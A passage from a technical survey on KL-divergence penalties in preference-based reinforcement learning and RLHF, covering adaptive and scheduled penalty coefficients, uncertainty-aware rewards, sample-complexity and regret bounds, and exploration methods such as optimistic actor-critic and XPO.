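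| Clipping | Range of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |

Having some limit mattered far more than its exact size. The score varied by only 0.03 between β = 1 and β = 10, and the best adaptive target scored 0.02 higher than the best fixed β. These scores are averages over all seven tasks, so they could hide larger differences on individual tasks. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* also cites work from the same period in which Heess and colleagues used the adaptive-β version to teach 3D robots to move.

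Some recent systems use a PID controller, the standard design in industrial control. If e is the measured KL divergence minus the target, the coefficient changes by

$$\Delta\beta = K_p\,e + K_i \sum e + K_d\,\Delta e$$

The three terms of a PID controller respond to the present error, the accumulated past error and the latest change in the error. The third term can prevent overshooting. If the target is 10 nats and the KL divergence is at 8 nats and rising by 1 nat per step, Ziegler's controller would lower β because the error is still negative. A PID controller with a large enough derivative gain, K_d, would already be raising β.

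*Forecast Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Electricity Load Scheduling* (2026) uses a PID controller to adjust PPO's per-update KL penalty while scheduling electricity use on dairy farms, and reports smoother convergence. Changing electricity tariffs keep altering the size of the rewards in this setting. PbRL has a similar problem each time new comparisons change the reward model.

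Zhou adjusts the reference penalty with a PID controller to keep the average divergence near 0.15 nats per token. In a later stage, where the model adapts to new inputs without labels, the divergence is measured from a moving average of the policy and kept between 0.10 and 0.20. Without the system's safety mechanisms, the divergence rose above 0.4 and accuracy collapsed. The training rewards combined correct answers with curiosity and coherence, so this is evidence about stability and not about human preferences.

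*LoGRA* (2026) sets the size of each step by predicting how much KL divergence the step will cause. With a KL budget of 0.00015 per update, a language model solved 71.0% of its test problems on the first attempt late in training. A budget ten times larger gave 63.4%, and a fixed step size with no KL control gave 70.3%. With only two runs per setting, the small advantage over no control could be chance. The drop with the larger budget is less likely to be chance, and it shows that a badly chosen KL limit can give worse results than having no limit.

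### Lowering β on a schedule

β can also follow a timetable that ignores the measured divergence. Kakkar and colleagues set it to 0.005 for the first 40 training steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. They compared this schedule with β = 0 throughout, using a small version of Google's Gemma 4.

The schedule raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points and slowed the loss of entropy, which fell from 0.40 to 0.20 with the schedule and to 0.10 without it. In the run without a penalty, entropy collapsed within 40 steps and accuracy stalled, while the run with the schedule was still improving after step 100. An early penalty seems to have preserved enough variety for the policy to keep finding better queries.

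Kakkar and colleagues did not test a constant small β, so the benefit may come from having a penalty early on rather than from removing it later. Their reward also came mainly from a program that ran each query and compared the output with the correct one, so the policy could move far from its starting point without making that part of the reward less reliable.

When the reward model is learned from preferences, a schedule that reduces β to zero removes the penalty just as the policy reaches responses unlike those in the comparisons. This schedule is safer if new comparisons keep arriving and the reward model improves. The gains from lowering β in RLHF, mentioned in the previous section, suggest that some decay can help there too, though resetting the reference did better.

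### Published settings

The table puts older settings first. The column on scale is needed to interpret any of the numbers.

| Source | Year | Setting | Reward | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, news summaries | 2019 | β = 0.1 | Learned from human choices | Reward variance 1; KL per response of up to 75 tokens |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 2019 | β = 0.03 | Learned from human choices | As above |
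| Ziegler and colleagues, style tasks | 2019 | Target of 6 or 10 nats | Learned from human choices | KL per 24-token response |
| Bai and colleagues | 2022 | β = 0.001 | Learned from human comparisons | KL usually below 100 nats |
| *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* | 2024 | Adaptive β, starting at 0.2–0.4 | Style classifiers | Final KL of at most 20 |
| Lee and colleagues | 2025 | β from 0.01 to 0.5 | Human comparisons, used directly | Log-probability ratios of whole responses |
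| Zhou | 2026 | Target of 0.15 nats | Correctness, curiosity and coherence | KL per token |
| Kakkar and colleagues | 2026 | β = 0.005, then 0.001, then 0 | Mainly the result of running the query | Rewards standardised within each prompt's group |

Lambert adds that open-instruct, a current training library, uses a fixed β of 0.05 and applies it directly in the loss.

The product of β and the KL divergence is easier to compare across studies than β alone. At β = 0.1, a policy 10 nats from the reference incurs a penalty of 1, which is one standard deviation of reward in Ziegler's units. The penalty on Bai and colleagues' policy was usually less than 0.1. In the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 0.1 changes a 50% preference to 52.5%, so their penalty could outweigh only very slight preferences.

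The 2026 settings in the table are a poor guide for PbRL because they come from systems whose rewards are not based on human preferences. In PbRL, β also has to compensate for errors in the reward model.

### Tying the limit to confidence in the reward model

None of these methods accounts for how reliable the reward model is. The rule from Aouad and colleagues in the previous section does so roughly, since it implies that a KL divergence beyond the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons has no benefit. For 5,000 comparisons, this limit is 8.5 nats, which lies between Ziegler's two targets. This is probably a coincidence, because the rule applies to the number of comparisons relevant to one prompt, and Ziegler's were spread over many.

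Wirth and colleagues ended their 2016 paper by proposing to link the update bound to confidence in the reward estimate, so that the policy could take larger steps when the estimate was good. One version of their algorithm drew many reward functions that fitted the expert's comparisons, and they could have measured confidence by how closely these functions agreed, taking smaller steps when they disagreed widely. But they used only the average or the most likely of these functions.

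Most later work leaves the KL limit unchanged and lowers uncertain rewards instead. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives a theoretical method that subtracts enough from each estimated reward that the result is unlikely to exceed the true reward. It subtracts less as comparisons cover more of the possible responses. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) trains a reward model that outputs a distribution of rewards for each response, then subtracts a multiple of the model's uncertainty from the reward and also applies an ordinary KL penalty.

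*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) gives a reason for using an uncertainty penalty as well as a KL penalty. The trainer estimates the KL penalty for a sampled response as β times ln(π/π_ref). If the policy samples a bad response that it has made half as likely as it was under the reference, this term is −0.69β, and subtracting it gives the response a small bonus. An uncertainty penalty would still lower the response's reward if the reward models' scores for it differed. The bonus is less of a fault than it sounds, since it only pulls the probability back towards the reference and disappears once the two are equal.

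Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive how large the deduction should be. They imagine an adversary who can replace the estimated distribution of a response's reward with a worse one, but pays β for each nat of KL divergence between the two. The worst case is an effective reward of

$$\tilde r = -\beta \ln \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

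For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this equals μ − σ²/(2β). The same β sets the penalties for leaving the reference policy and for uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues use one coefficient for simplicity and acknowledge that the two penalties could have different ones.

Under this rule, lowering β no longer makes every high-scoring response likely. The optimal policy multiplies a response's reference probability by exp(μ/β − σ²/(2β²)), up to a constant factor. Halving β doubles the first term but quadruples the second. The one-in-a-million response from earlier has a reward advantage of 1.38 over responses whose rewards are certain. At β = 0.1, its optimal probability is 50% if its own reward is also certain, about 1% if σ = 0.3, and less than one in 100,000 if σ = 0.5.

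Whatever the value of β, the policy can raise the odds of such a response by a factor of at most exp(μ²/(2σ²)), where μ is now the response's advantage over the others and σ is the standard deviation of that advantage. To go from odds of one in a million to even odds, μ must be at least 5.3 times σ. Collecting more comparisons can raise this limit by reducing σ, but changing β cannot.

The formula for a normal distribution is less reliable when β is small. Suppose ten reward models score a response, and eight give it 1 and two give it −1.

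| β | Average score | Exact worst case | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | −0.84 | −2.96 |

At β = 0.1, the approximation falls far below the lowest score from any of the reward models. Hahami and colleagues note this but still recommend the approximation as a default, because a small group of reward models gives little information about the distribution's exact shape. With five models, the variance estimate alone has a typical error of 71%. Since many runs use β of 0.1 or less, the default may be far too cautious in practice. The paper reports no training results that would settle this.

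DPO's updates can also account for uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses a reward model that outputs uncertainty estimates. High uncertainty about the preferred response weakens the update, while high uncertainty about the rejected response strengthens it and lowers that response's probability further.

Other methods change β itself. *β-DPO* (2024) sets one β for each batch. According to Lee and colleagues, it raises β when the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses are far apart, on the assumption that the model can learn little from such pairs.

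Lee and colleagues' ε-DPO sets a separate β for each pair. It uses the logit mixture described above to estimate how the policy would behave at a slightly lower and a slightly higher β. It lowers β for a pair if the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses grows steadily as β falls, raises β if the gap grows as β rises, and otherwise leaves β unchanged. The average β over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step. The method reuses numbers that DPO has already computed, so it adds almost no computation.

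ε-DPO raised β mostly for pairs with a small implicit reward gap, where the model was least sure. At a higher β, the optimal policy moves less to express the same preference, so this adjustment roughly matches the 2016 proposal. Lee and colleagues instead emphasise that a higher β strengthens the training signal from confusing pairs.

ε-DPO's choices are the opposite of β-DPO's, yet both beat ordinary DPO. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the length-corrected win rates were 40.3% for DPO, 43.4% for β-DPO and 46.4% for ε-DPO. The β-DPO figure comes from its own paper, so the comparison is not fully controlled. Still, if opposite rules both help, the size of the implicit reward gap is probably not a settled guide to how far the policy should move.

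Lowering the reward of uncertain responses also limits exploration, because the policy then rarely produces them, and they are often the responses on which a new comparison would be most informative. This is reasonable when the comparisons are fixed, because nobody can resolve the uncertainty. When evaluators can still make new comparisons, it may be better to seek such responses out. Hahami and colleagues' framework also allows for this. Without the adversary, a Bayesian version of the same derivation gives μ + σ²/(2β), which raises the reward of an uncertain response by as much as the cautious version lowers it.

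## How the penalty changes the number of samples needed

The sample complexity of a learning problem is the number of samples a learner needs before its policy's value is, with high probability, within ε of the best achievable. In PbRL a sample is one comparison, though many theory papers use numeric rewards instead. When learning proceeds in rounds, theorists usually measure regret, which is the total amount by which the policies fall short of the best one over T rounds.

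Without a KL penalty, the standard sample complexity is about 1/ε² and the standard regret grows like √T. Both rates arise because the error of an average of n samples shrinks like 1/√n. If evaluators prefer one response to another 51% of the time, the observed share is typically off by 5 percentage points after 100 comparisons and by half a point after 10,000.

When performance is measured as reward minus a KL penalty, recent papers prove a sample complexity of about 1/(βε) and a regret that grows like log T. At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, 1/(βε) is 1,000, while 1/ε² is 10,000. The gap in regret is wider. Over a million rounds, a shortfall of 1/√t in round t adds up to about 2,000, while a shortfall of 1/t adds up to about 14. These formulas leave out constants, some of which are very large.

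### Why small errors cost so little

A policy π falls short of the best penalised value by exactly β KL(π‖π*), which follows from the formula derived earlier for the closed-form optimum π*. KL divergence grows with the square of the distance near its minimum, so a policy slightly away from π* loses very little. This property is called strong concavity, meaning the objective curves downwards at least as sharply as some parabola.

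Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B equal probability. A is really better by e/2, but the reward model rates B higher by e/2, so its estimate of the gap is off by e. Without a penalty, the learner always picks B and loses e/2. With a penalty it only leans towards B, and its shortfall on the penalised objective is

$$\frac{e}{2}\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{e}{4\beta}\right)$$

| Error in the estimated gap | Loss without a penalty | Loss at β = 0.1 |
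|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.046 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.012 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.0031 |

The penalty has little effect when the error e is well above β. For errors well below β, the loss is about e²/(8β). Since the squared error of an estimate from n samples shrinks like 1/n, the loss does too.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove the general version for any number of responses:

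$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat r - r)^2\big]$$

Here π̂ is the optimal policy for the estimated reward r̂, and the average is over responses from a policy that is optimal for some mixture of r̂ and the true reward r. Earlier analyses bounded the loss by the average absolute error, as in the unpenalised case. That error shrinks only like 1/√n, so they arrived at a sample count on the order of 1/ε² even for the penalised objective.

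### The first fast rate and its conditions

Zhao and colleagues obtain the fast rate with a two-stage method, for numeric ratings and for Bradley–Terry comparisons. The learner first collects samples from the reference model, fits a reward model and computes the optimal policy for it. It then collects more samples from this new policy and refits the reward model to everything. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the two stages need about

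$$\frac{D^2}{\beta^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon}$$

samples. D² measures coverage. It is the most by which a reward model's squared error on a single response can exceed its average squared error on the reference's responses.

The number of samples in the first stage doesn't depend on ε, so the first stage makes up a smaller share of the total as the target becomes stricter. With D² = 100 and β = 0.1, it takes 10,000 samples. At ε = 0.01, the second stage adds 1,000, so the total is no better than 1/ε², which is 10,000. At ε = 0.001, the total is 20,000, while 1/ε² is a million. But for a one-in-a-million response whose reward can't be inferred from other responses, D² is about a million, and the first stage takes about 100 million samples.

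Learning from comparisons multiplies the number of samples needed in both stages by e^B, where B is the range of the rewards. This factor is about 2.7 for B = 1, 148 for B = 5 and 22,000 for B = 10. With numeric ratings, the factor is only B². Comparisons need more samples because comparing two responses with very different rewards gives little information. Zhao and colleagues note that the e^B factor is common in RLHF theory.

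They also prove that any method needs at least the smaller of 1/(βε) and 1/ε² samples in the worst case, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The fast rate of 1/(βε) therefore applies only when ε is smaller than β.

Noisy labels increase the number of comparisons needed under both rates. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) studies comparisons in which each label is flipped at random to protect the evaluator's privacy. If a label is correct with probability α, a learner needs 1/(2α − 1)² times as many comparisons as it would with accurate labels. That is about 4.7 times as many when 27% of labels are flipped. For a fixed dataset, the paper's method keeps both the 1/(βε) rate and the factor e^B.

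### Greedy sampling

An ordinary greedy learner always follows its current best estimate, so if a good response loses its first few comparisons, the learner can stop producing it and never correct the mistake. The standard remedy is optimism, which adds a bonus to the estimated reward of responses the learner knows little about. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that under a KL penalty, a greedy learner can achieve regret that grows like log T without this bonus.

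In each round, the algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, and an evaluator compares them. The algorithm then refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far and adopts the optimal policy for that model.

The KL penalty keeps the policy random. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy for any reward function keeps every response's probability within a factor of e^(1/β) of its reference probability. The learner therefore still sometimes produces a response no matter how badly the reward model misjudges it, and new comparisons can correct the error.

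The same factor measures how rarely an underrated response may appear, so it also enters the bound. For a fixed dataset and Bradley–Terry preferences, the number of comparisons needed is

$$\frac{6\,e^{2/\beta+1}}{\beta}\cdot\frac{C\,\ln(N/p)}{\varepsilon}$$

where C measures how well the data cover pairs of reference responses (it is 1 if the data match the reference), N is the number of candidate reward functions and p is the allowed chance of failure.

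| β | e^(1/β) | First factor in the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 121 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 1,780 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 1.8 million |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 79 billion |

At β = 0.1, this bound is smaller than 1/ε² only when ε is below about 10⁻¹¹. The theorem also covers preferences that no reward function can represent, such as a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. For these preferences, the first factor is about 95,000 at β = 1 and about 10³⁹ at β = 0.1.

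Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. In their simulations with six possible responses, greedy sampling did about as well as sampling with two levels of optimism, though its regret was slightly higher in the long run. But they ran the simulations at β = 1, where the factor is small, so the results provide little evidence about weaker penalties.

The online version of the bound also contains the eluder dimension, which roughly measures how often a new response can surprise a learner whose reward model fits all the earlier ones. For K unrelated responses it is about K, a hopelessly large number for text. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove it for both numeric rewards and comparisons. For numeric rewards their regret bound is, up to a constant,

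$$\frac{e^{2/\beta}}{\beta}\,\ln T\,\ln\frac{NT}{p}$$

The bound for greedy sampling contains the term e^(2/β) because greedy sampling leaves exploration to the policy's own randomness. The corresponding bound for optimism has the eluder dimension instead. Ignoring logarithmic factors, greedy sampling has the better guarantee when β is above 2 divided by the natural logarithm of the eluder dimension. That threshold is 0.29 for a dimension of 1,000 and 0.14 for a million. At β = 0.1, e^(2/β) is 485 million.

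Stronger assumptions can remove it. Lee, Hong and colleagues (*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, 2026) assume that d known features describe each response and that the available responses cover every direction in feature space. Greedy sampling that learns from comparisons then has a regret of about d⁴(log T)²/β, multiplied by a constant that depends on how good the coverage is. They also show that any strongly convex penalty, not just KL divergence, gives the fast rate, because it makes the loss quadratic in the estimation error.

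However, the factor d⁴ is large. Lee and colleagues also prove a slower bound of about d²√T. With ten features and both β and the coverage constant equal to 1, the fast bound falls below this one only after about two billion rounds.

### Regret with a bonus

*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) nearly settles the question for numeric rewards and K separate choices. Its optimistic algorithm adds a bonus to each choice's average reward. The bonus is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the algorithm has tried that choice. The algorithm then adopts the optimal policy for these raised estimates.

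The squared error for a choice tried n times is about 1/n, and each round adds about 1/β times that error to the regret. Summing 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … for each of the K choices gives a total regret of about (K/β) log T over T rounds. The proven upper bound has an extra factor of log T, but no factor exponential in 1/β. There is also a proven lower bound: on some problems, every algorithm has regret of at least about (K/β) log T.

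These results hold when 1/β is at most √(T/K). With a weaker penalty, the regret is about √(KT), the same as with no penalty. For 100 choices, the fast regime starts after 10,000 rounds when β = 0.1, but after 100 million when β = 0.001. In a simulation with four choices and a million rounds, regret without a penalty grew like √T throughout. With a penalty, its growth slowed over time, most of all for the strongest penalties.

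### Tasks with many steps

In robot control, a learner also has to find out where its actions lead. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, studies this cost separately, assuming that the learner knows the numeric reward of every action and can query a simulator in any situation. With N queries for each pair of situation and action, the worst-case loss is about

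$$\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{H^3}{N}},\ \frac{H^3}{\beta N}\right\}$$

where H is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better over a wide range of ε. Earlier fast rates grew like H⁵.

The two parts of the formula are equal when N, the number of queries per pair, is H³/β². For H = 100, the fast 1/N rate therefore starts at about a million queries per pair if β = 1, and at about 100 million if β = 0.1. In simulations with H = 40, the loss first fell like 1/√N and then like 1/N, staying within a factor of 3.6 of the formula. The exponent of three on H comes from situations that the policy visits repeatedly, because an error about one of them counts again at each visit. When Liu changed the task so that no situation could recur, the loss grew only like H².

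With a fixed dataset, the number of samples also depends on what the data cover. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, has the learner estimate both numeric rewards and random transitions from such a dataset. Some problems then require at least about

$$\frac{K\,C\,H^3}{\varepsilon\,\max\{\varepsilon,\beta\}}$$

samples, where K is the number of pairs of situation and action, and C is the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy visits a pair and how often the data contain it. A pessimistic method, which lowers uncertain estimates, matches this rate when β is at least 1.4H. That is a very strong penalty, since it keeps the optimal policy from much more than doubling the probability of any action. For weaker penalties, the proven rate is worse by a factor of H unless the dataset is already large.

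Data from the reference policy may also cover the optimal policy poorly. If transitions are deterministic, as in text generation, a complete trajectory is at most e^(H/β) times as likely under the optimal policy as under the reference. There is no such fixed limit when transitions are random. For example, when β = 6H, an outcome with a 1% chance under the optimal policy is only guaranteed about a 0.006% chance under the reference, and this guarantee weakens quickly as β falls.

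Liu also gives an example in which greedy estimation fails on reference data. One common action succeeds 75% of the time, and thousands of rare ones succeed 50% of the time. The data contain each rare action about once, and many of them succeed by chance. The greedy learner therefore estimates their success rate at 100% and gives them at least half of its probability. With H = 100 and 200,000 recorded steps, this happens at any β up to 2.8 and lowers the average value by at least 8.9, compared with a value of 74 for the common action. The pessimistic method avoids this error given enough data.

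This doesn't contradict the greedy sampling theorem, even though the example uses numeric rewards and the theorem uses comparisons. Rescaling returns so that the largest possible return is 1 turns a β of 2.8 into about 0.03, which makes e^(2/β) around 10³⁰.

| Source | Feedback | Main result when β is large enough | Large factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Ratings or comparisons | 1/(βε) samples after a first stage of D²/β² | e^B for comparisons |
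| Wu and colleagues, private labels | Comparisons | 1/(βε) samples | e^B |
| Wu and colleagues, greedy sampling | Comparisons | log T regret; 1/ε samples from fixed data | Exponential in 1/β |
| Lee and colleagues | Comparisons | (log T)²/β regret | d⁴ |
| Ji and colleagues | Numeric rewards | K(log T)²/β regret | None exponential |
| Wang and colleagues | Numeric rewards or comparisons | Regret polynomial in log T | e^(2/β) |
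| Liu, simulator | Known numeric rewards | Loss of H³/(βN) | H³ |
| Liu, fixed data | Numeric rewards | KCH³/(βε) samples for β ≥ 1.4H | H³ and coverage |

### Converting back to plain reward

Every fast rate in the table compares the learner with the best policy under the penalty, which may get much less reward than the best policy without it. Suppose the best response has reward r* and a reference probability of 1/C. A policy that always gives this response has a KL divergence of ln C from the reference, so its penalised value is r* − β ln C. The best policy under the penalty has at least this penalised value, so its reward is at most β ln C below r*.

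To guarantee that this cost stays below ε/2, β must be at most ε/(2 ln C). Substituting this value into the fast rate gives

$$\frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon} = \frac{2\ln C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

| Reference probability of the best response | ε | Largest β | 1/(βε) | 1/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 0.011 | 920 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 0.0011 | 92,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1 | 0.0036 | 2,800 | 100 |
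| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 0.00036 | 280,000 | 10,000 |

(If the learning error has to fit into the other half of ε, the figures for 1/(βε) double.)

The penalty doesn't slow learning this much. In every row β is below ε, where the fast formula no longer applies and the two-part bounds return to 1/ε². Liu makes the same conversion for tasks with many steps and also recovers the ordinary rate. The greedy sampling bound is much larger because its factor e^(2/β) is about 10²⁴⁰ at β = 0.0036.

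Ji and colleagues point out that when researchers measure KL-regularised methods by plain reward, the 1/ε² lower bound on the number of samples still applies, whatever the algorithm. They also warn that logarithmic regret on the penalised objective does not guarantee low regret in plain reward.

The conversion loses at most β ln C in reward, and the actual loss depends on how much better the best response is. Suppose β = 0.05 and the best response has a reference probability of one in a million, so that β ln C is 0.69. If its reward is 0.5 higher than that of every other response, the optimal policy under the penalty produces it only 2.2% of the time and falls 0.49 short of the best reward. If its reward is 0.9 higher, the policy produces it 98.5% of the time and falls only 0.014 short. A large advantage therefore makes the loss small, but it also makes the unpenalised problem easier, because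 larger differences take fewer comparisons to detect.

### When the penalty saves comparisons

The saving is real when the penalised objective is what the designer wants, as in Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, where the penalty also kept the text coherent. A learner that needs an accuracy ε finer than β then needs about β/ε times fewer samples. At β = 0.1, this is ten times fewer for ε = 0.01 and no saving for ε = 0.1.

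Even then, the fast rate starts only after about 1/β² samples, which is 100 at β = 0.1 but a million at β = 0.001, the coefficient Bai and colleagues used. The omitted factors, such as e^B, raise this number further. The human preference datasets described earlier, which range from a few thousand to a few hundred thousand comparisons, are therefore probably too small to benefit from it at β = 0.001.

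If the designer wants the highest reward and uses the penalty only to make training stable, a fast rate mostly reflects an easier goal. With a large enough penalty, the learner needs no data. Liu proves that the reference policy is within H³/(8β) of the penalised optimum. For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is 1/(8β), so at β = 12.5 the reference policy already meets a target of ε = 0.01.

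The same thing happens less obviously at moderate values of β. At β = 1, a response that appears once in a million samples under the reference policy appears at most 2.7 times in a million under the penalised optimum. A learner can come very close to this optimum without ever seeing that response, even if it is by far the best one.

All these results count labels or environment samples, and most assume the learner can compute the optimal policy for any estimated reward. In practice, a language model has to approach that policy by sampling, so a rare good response still has to be sampled before anyone can compare it with another.

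## Directing exploration inside the limit

Passive exploration finds a response only as often as the policy writes it. The alternative is to choose behaviour based on what a comparison would reveal about it. PbRL researchers tried this on robots from the beginning, well before anyone applied it to language models.

### Criteria from robot control

*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), one of the field's founding papers, scores each candidate policy by its estimated value plus a diversity term, which measures how far the policy's behaviour is from everything the expert has already seen. This term rewards any kind of novelty, including a robot falling over in a new way.

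A year later they replaced it with the expected utility of selection, the expected value of whichever behaviour the expert picks. Suppose the best known behaviour is worth 1. Adding a new one that is certainly worth 0 leaves the expected utility at 1, however novel the behaviour is. Adding one that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2 raises it to 1.5, because the expert can keep the old behaviour if the new one turns out worse. Uncertainty about a new behaviour therefore raises the expected utility only if that behaviour might be better than the best known one.

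The learner in Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) looked for disagreement between policies. It sampled two policies that fitted the comparisons so far, ran both from the same situation, and asked the expert to compare the runs only if they differed enough. Christiano and colleagues used a criterion that needs less computation. They trained several reward models, used each to predict the winner of many candidate pairs, and sent raters the pairs on which the predictions varied most. On some tasks this method did worse than picking pairs at random. The method also chooses only among clips that the policy has already produced, so it can't by itself widen the policy's behaviour.

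The more careful criteria scale badly. Computing the expected utility of selection means running every candidate policy to see what it does and, for each one, averaging over all the reward functions that fit the comparisons. This is feasible for a controller with a few dozen parameters, but Li, Oh and Li (2025) write in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that the explicit uncertainty estimates others have tried for language models generally take too much computation at that scale.

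### One policy to exploit, another to explore

A learner can also split the work between two policies. Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019) did this for simulated robots with known rewards in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*. Leading algorithms at the time, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), estimated each action's value with two networks and used the lower estimate. This prevents overrating actions, but the policy can settle on a peak in the lower estimate that doesn't exist in the true values, and then rarely try the actions that would reveal the error.

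Optimistic Actor-Critic (OAC) keeps the cautious estimate for training the target policy π_T and collects its data with a separate explorer π_E, which it chooses afresh in every situation:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\mu_Q + b\,\sigma_Q] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi_T) \le \delta$$

Here μ_Q is the average of the two networks' estimates, σ_Q is half the gap between them, and b sets the degree of optimism. OAC approximates the optimistic estimate with a straight line near the target's average action. The explorer then has the same spread s as the target, and with a single action dimension its mean moves by s√(2δ) in the direction that raises the optimistic estimate. This shift is a fifth of a standard deviation at δ = 0.02 and a full standard deviation at δ = 0.5. The networks' uncertainty affects only the direction of the shift, so the explorer moves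 just as far when the networks nearly agree.

On Humanoid, the hardest of the five tasks, OAC scored 5,033 and SAC 4,586, with 90% confidence intervals of about ±150 and ±120. Replacing the optimistic estimate with the cautious one lowered performance on Humanoid and made little difference elsewhere. On Ant, a wide range of δ values worked well. The bound keeps the explorer's data relevant to the target policy and keeps the explorer in the region where the straight-line approximation holds.

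*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* uses two policies for comparisons. The main policy is the penalised optimum for the current reward estimate. The explorer supplies the other response in each pair, and the algorithm chooses it to make the reward difference between the two policies as uncertain as possible, subject to

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi_{\text{main}}) \le U(\pi_E, \pi_{\text{main}})$$

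where U is a bound on the error in that estimated difference. With high probability, the best penalised policy π* satisfies this condition, for a simple reason. Under the estimated reward, π* is worse than the main policy by exactly β KL(π*‖π_main). Under the true reward it is at least as good. The estimate must therefore be wrong about the difference between the two policies by at least β KL(π*‖π_main), and U bounds that error.

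The search region thus contains the best policy and shrinks as comparisons accumulate. At β = 0.1, the explorer can move 1 nat from the main policy when the reward uncertainty is 0.1 units, and 0.1 nats when it is 0.01. In 2016, Wirth and colleagues proposed the opposite rule, which allows larger steps when the reward estimate is good. Both rules make sense because theirs constrains the policy that the learner will keep, whereas an explorer only gathers data.

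For rewards that are linear in d features, the method needs about d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons, even if the existing data don't cover the best policy. The factor 1/γ² grows quickly with the size of the rewards, from about 26 if they are at most 1 to about 23,000 if they can reach 5.

Nobody can compute U exactly for a neural network, so practitioners use substitutes for the explorer. Anthropic compared responses from checkpoints at different stages of training, and Meta's Llama 2 project also varied the sampling temperature. Another option is to take the best of n responses from the main policy. For n = 8, the resulting distribution has a KL divergence of at most about 1.2 nats from that policy. All of these methods produce varied pairs, but none selects pairs specifically for their uncertainty.

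The paper's controlled experiment doesn't test the explorer either. With a 3-billion-parameter model, an online version that took its second response from the starting model reached a gold reward of 2.67, while offline DPO reached 2.15 with the same number of comparisons. A method that used a reward model to rank fresh responses, without collecting new labels, reached 2.59. Most of the gain seems to come from training on newer responses.

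### A bonus inside the DPO loss

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, do without a second policy and without any explicit estimate of uncertainty. Their algorithm, XPO, adds one term to DPO. In each round, the current policy writes one response and the reference writes another, ỹ. An evaluator compares the two, and the next policy minimises

$$\alpha \sum_i \ln \pi(\tilde y_i)\;-\;\sum_i \ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_i^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_i^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^-)}\right)$$

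where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the other one. The second sum is the ordinary DPO loss. The first sum makes the reference's responses less likely, and α sets its weight.

This is a form of optimism. DPO's formula sets β ln(π(ỹ)/π_ref(ỹ)) equal to r(ỹ) − β ln Z, where β ln Z is the highest penalised value any policy can reach under the reward r. The comparisons fix the reward differences among responses that evaluators have seen. If the policy gives those responses a lower probability, that implies a higher β ln Z, which means some response not yet compared is much better.

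Suppose the reference policy produces a common response 99% of the time and a rare one 1% of the time, and every comparison so far has paired the common response with itself. The DPO loss is then the same for all policies, so only the exploration bonus changes the policy. It moves probability to the rare response until the policy samples it. If the rare response loses the comparison, the DPO loss lowers its probability again.

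The bonus takes probability away from common responses without specifying where it should go, which is a limitation for text. Suppose one response has half the reference's probability and a million unrelated responses share the other half. Removing the common one only doubles the chance of each of the others. A language model may do better because responses share wording and ideas, so changing the probability of one also changes the probability of others, but this depends on how the network generalises.

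The guarantee for XPO reflects this through a quantity called coverability. Imagine the most helpful dataset possible for a given class of policies. Coverability is the largest factor by which any policy in the class can favour a response compared with that dataset. It is at most 2 when there are two possible responses, and about a million in the example above if the class contains a policy for each response. Leaving out logarithmic factors and constants, XPO needs about

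$$\frac{(V+R)^2\,e^{4R}\,C_{\text{cov}}\,\ln N}{\varepsilon^2}$$

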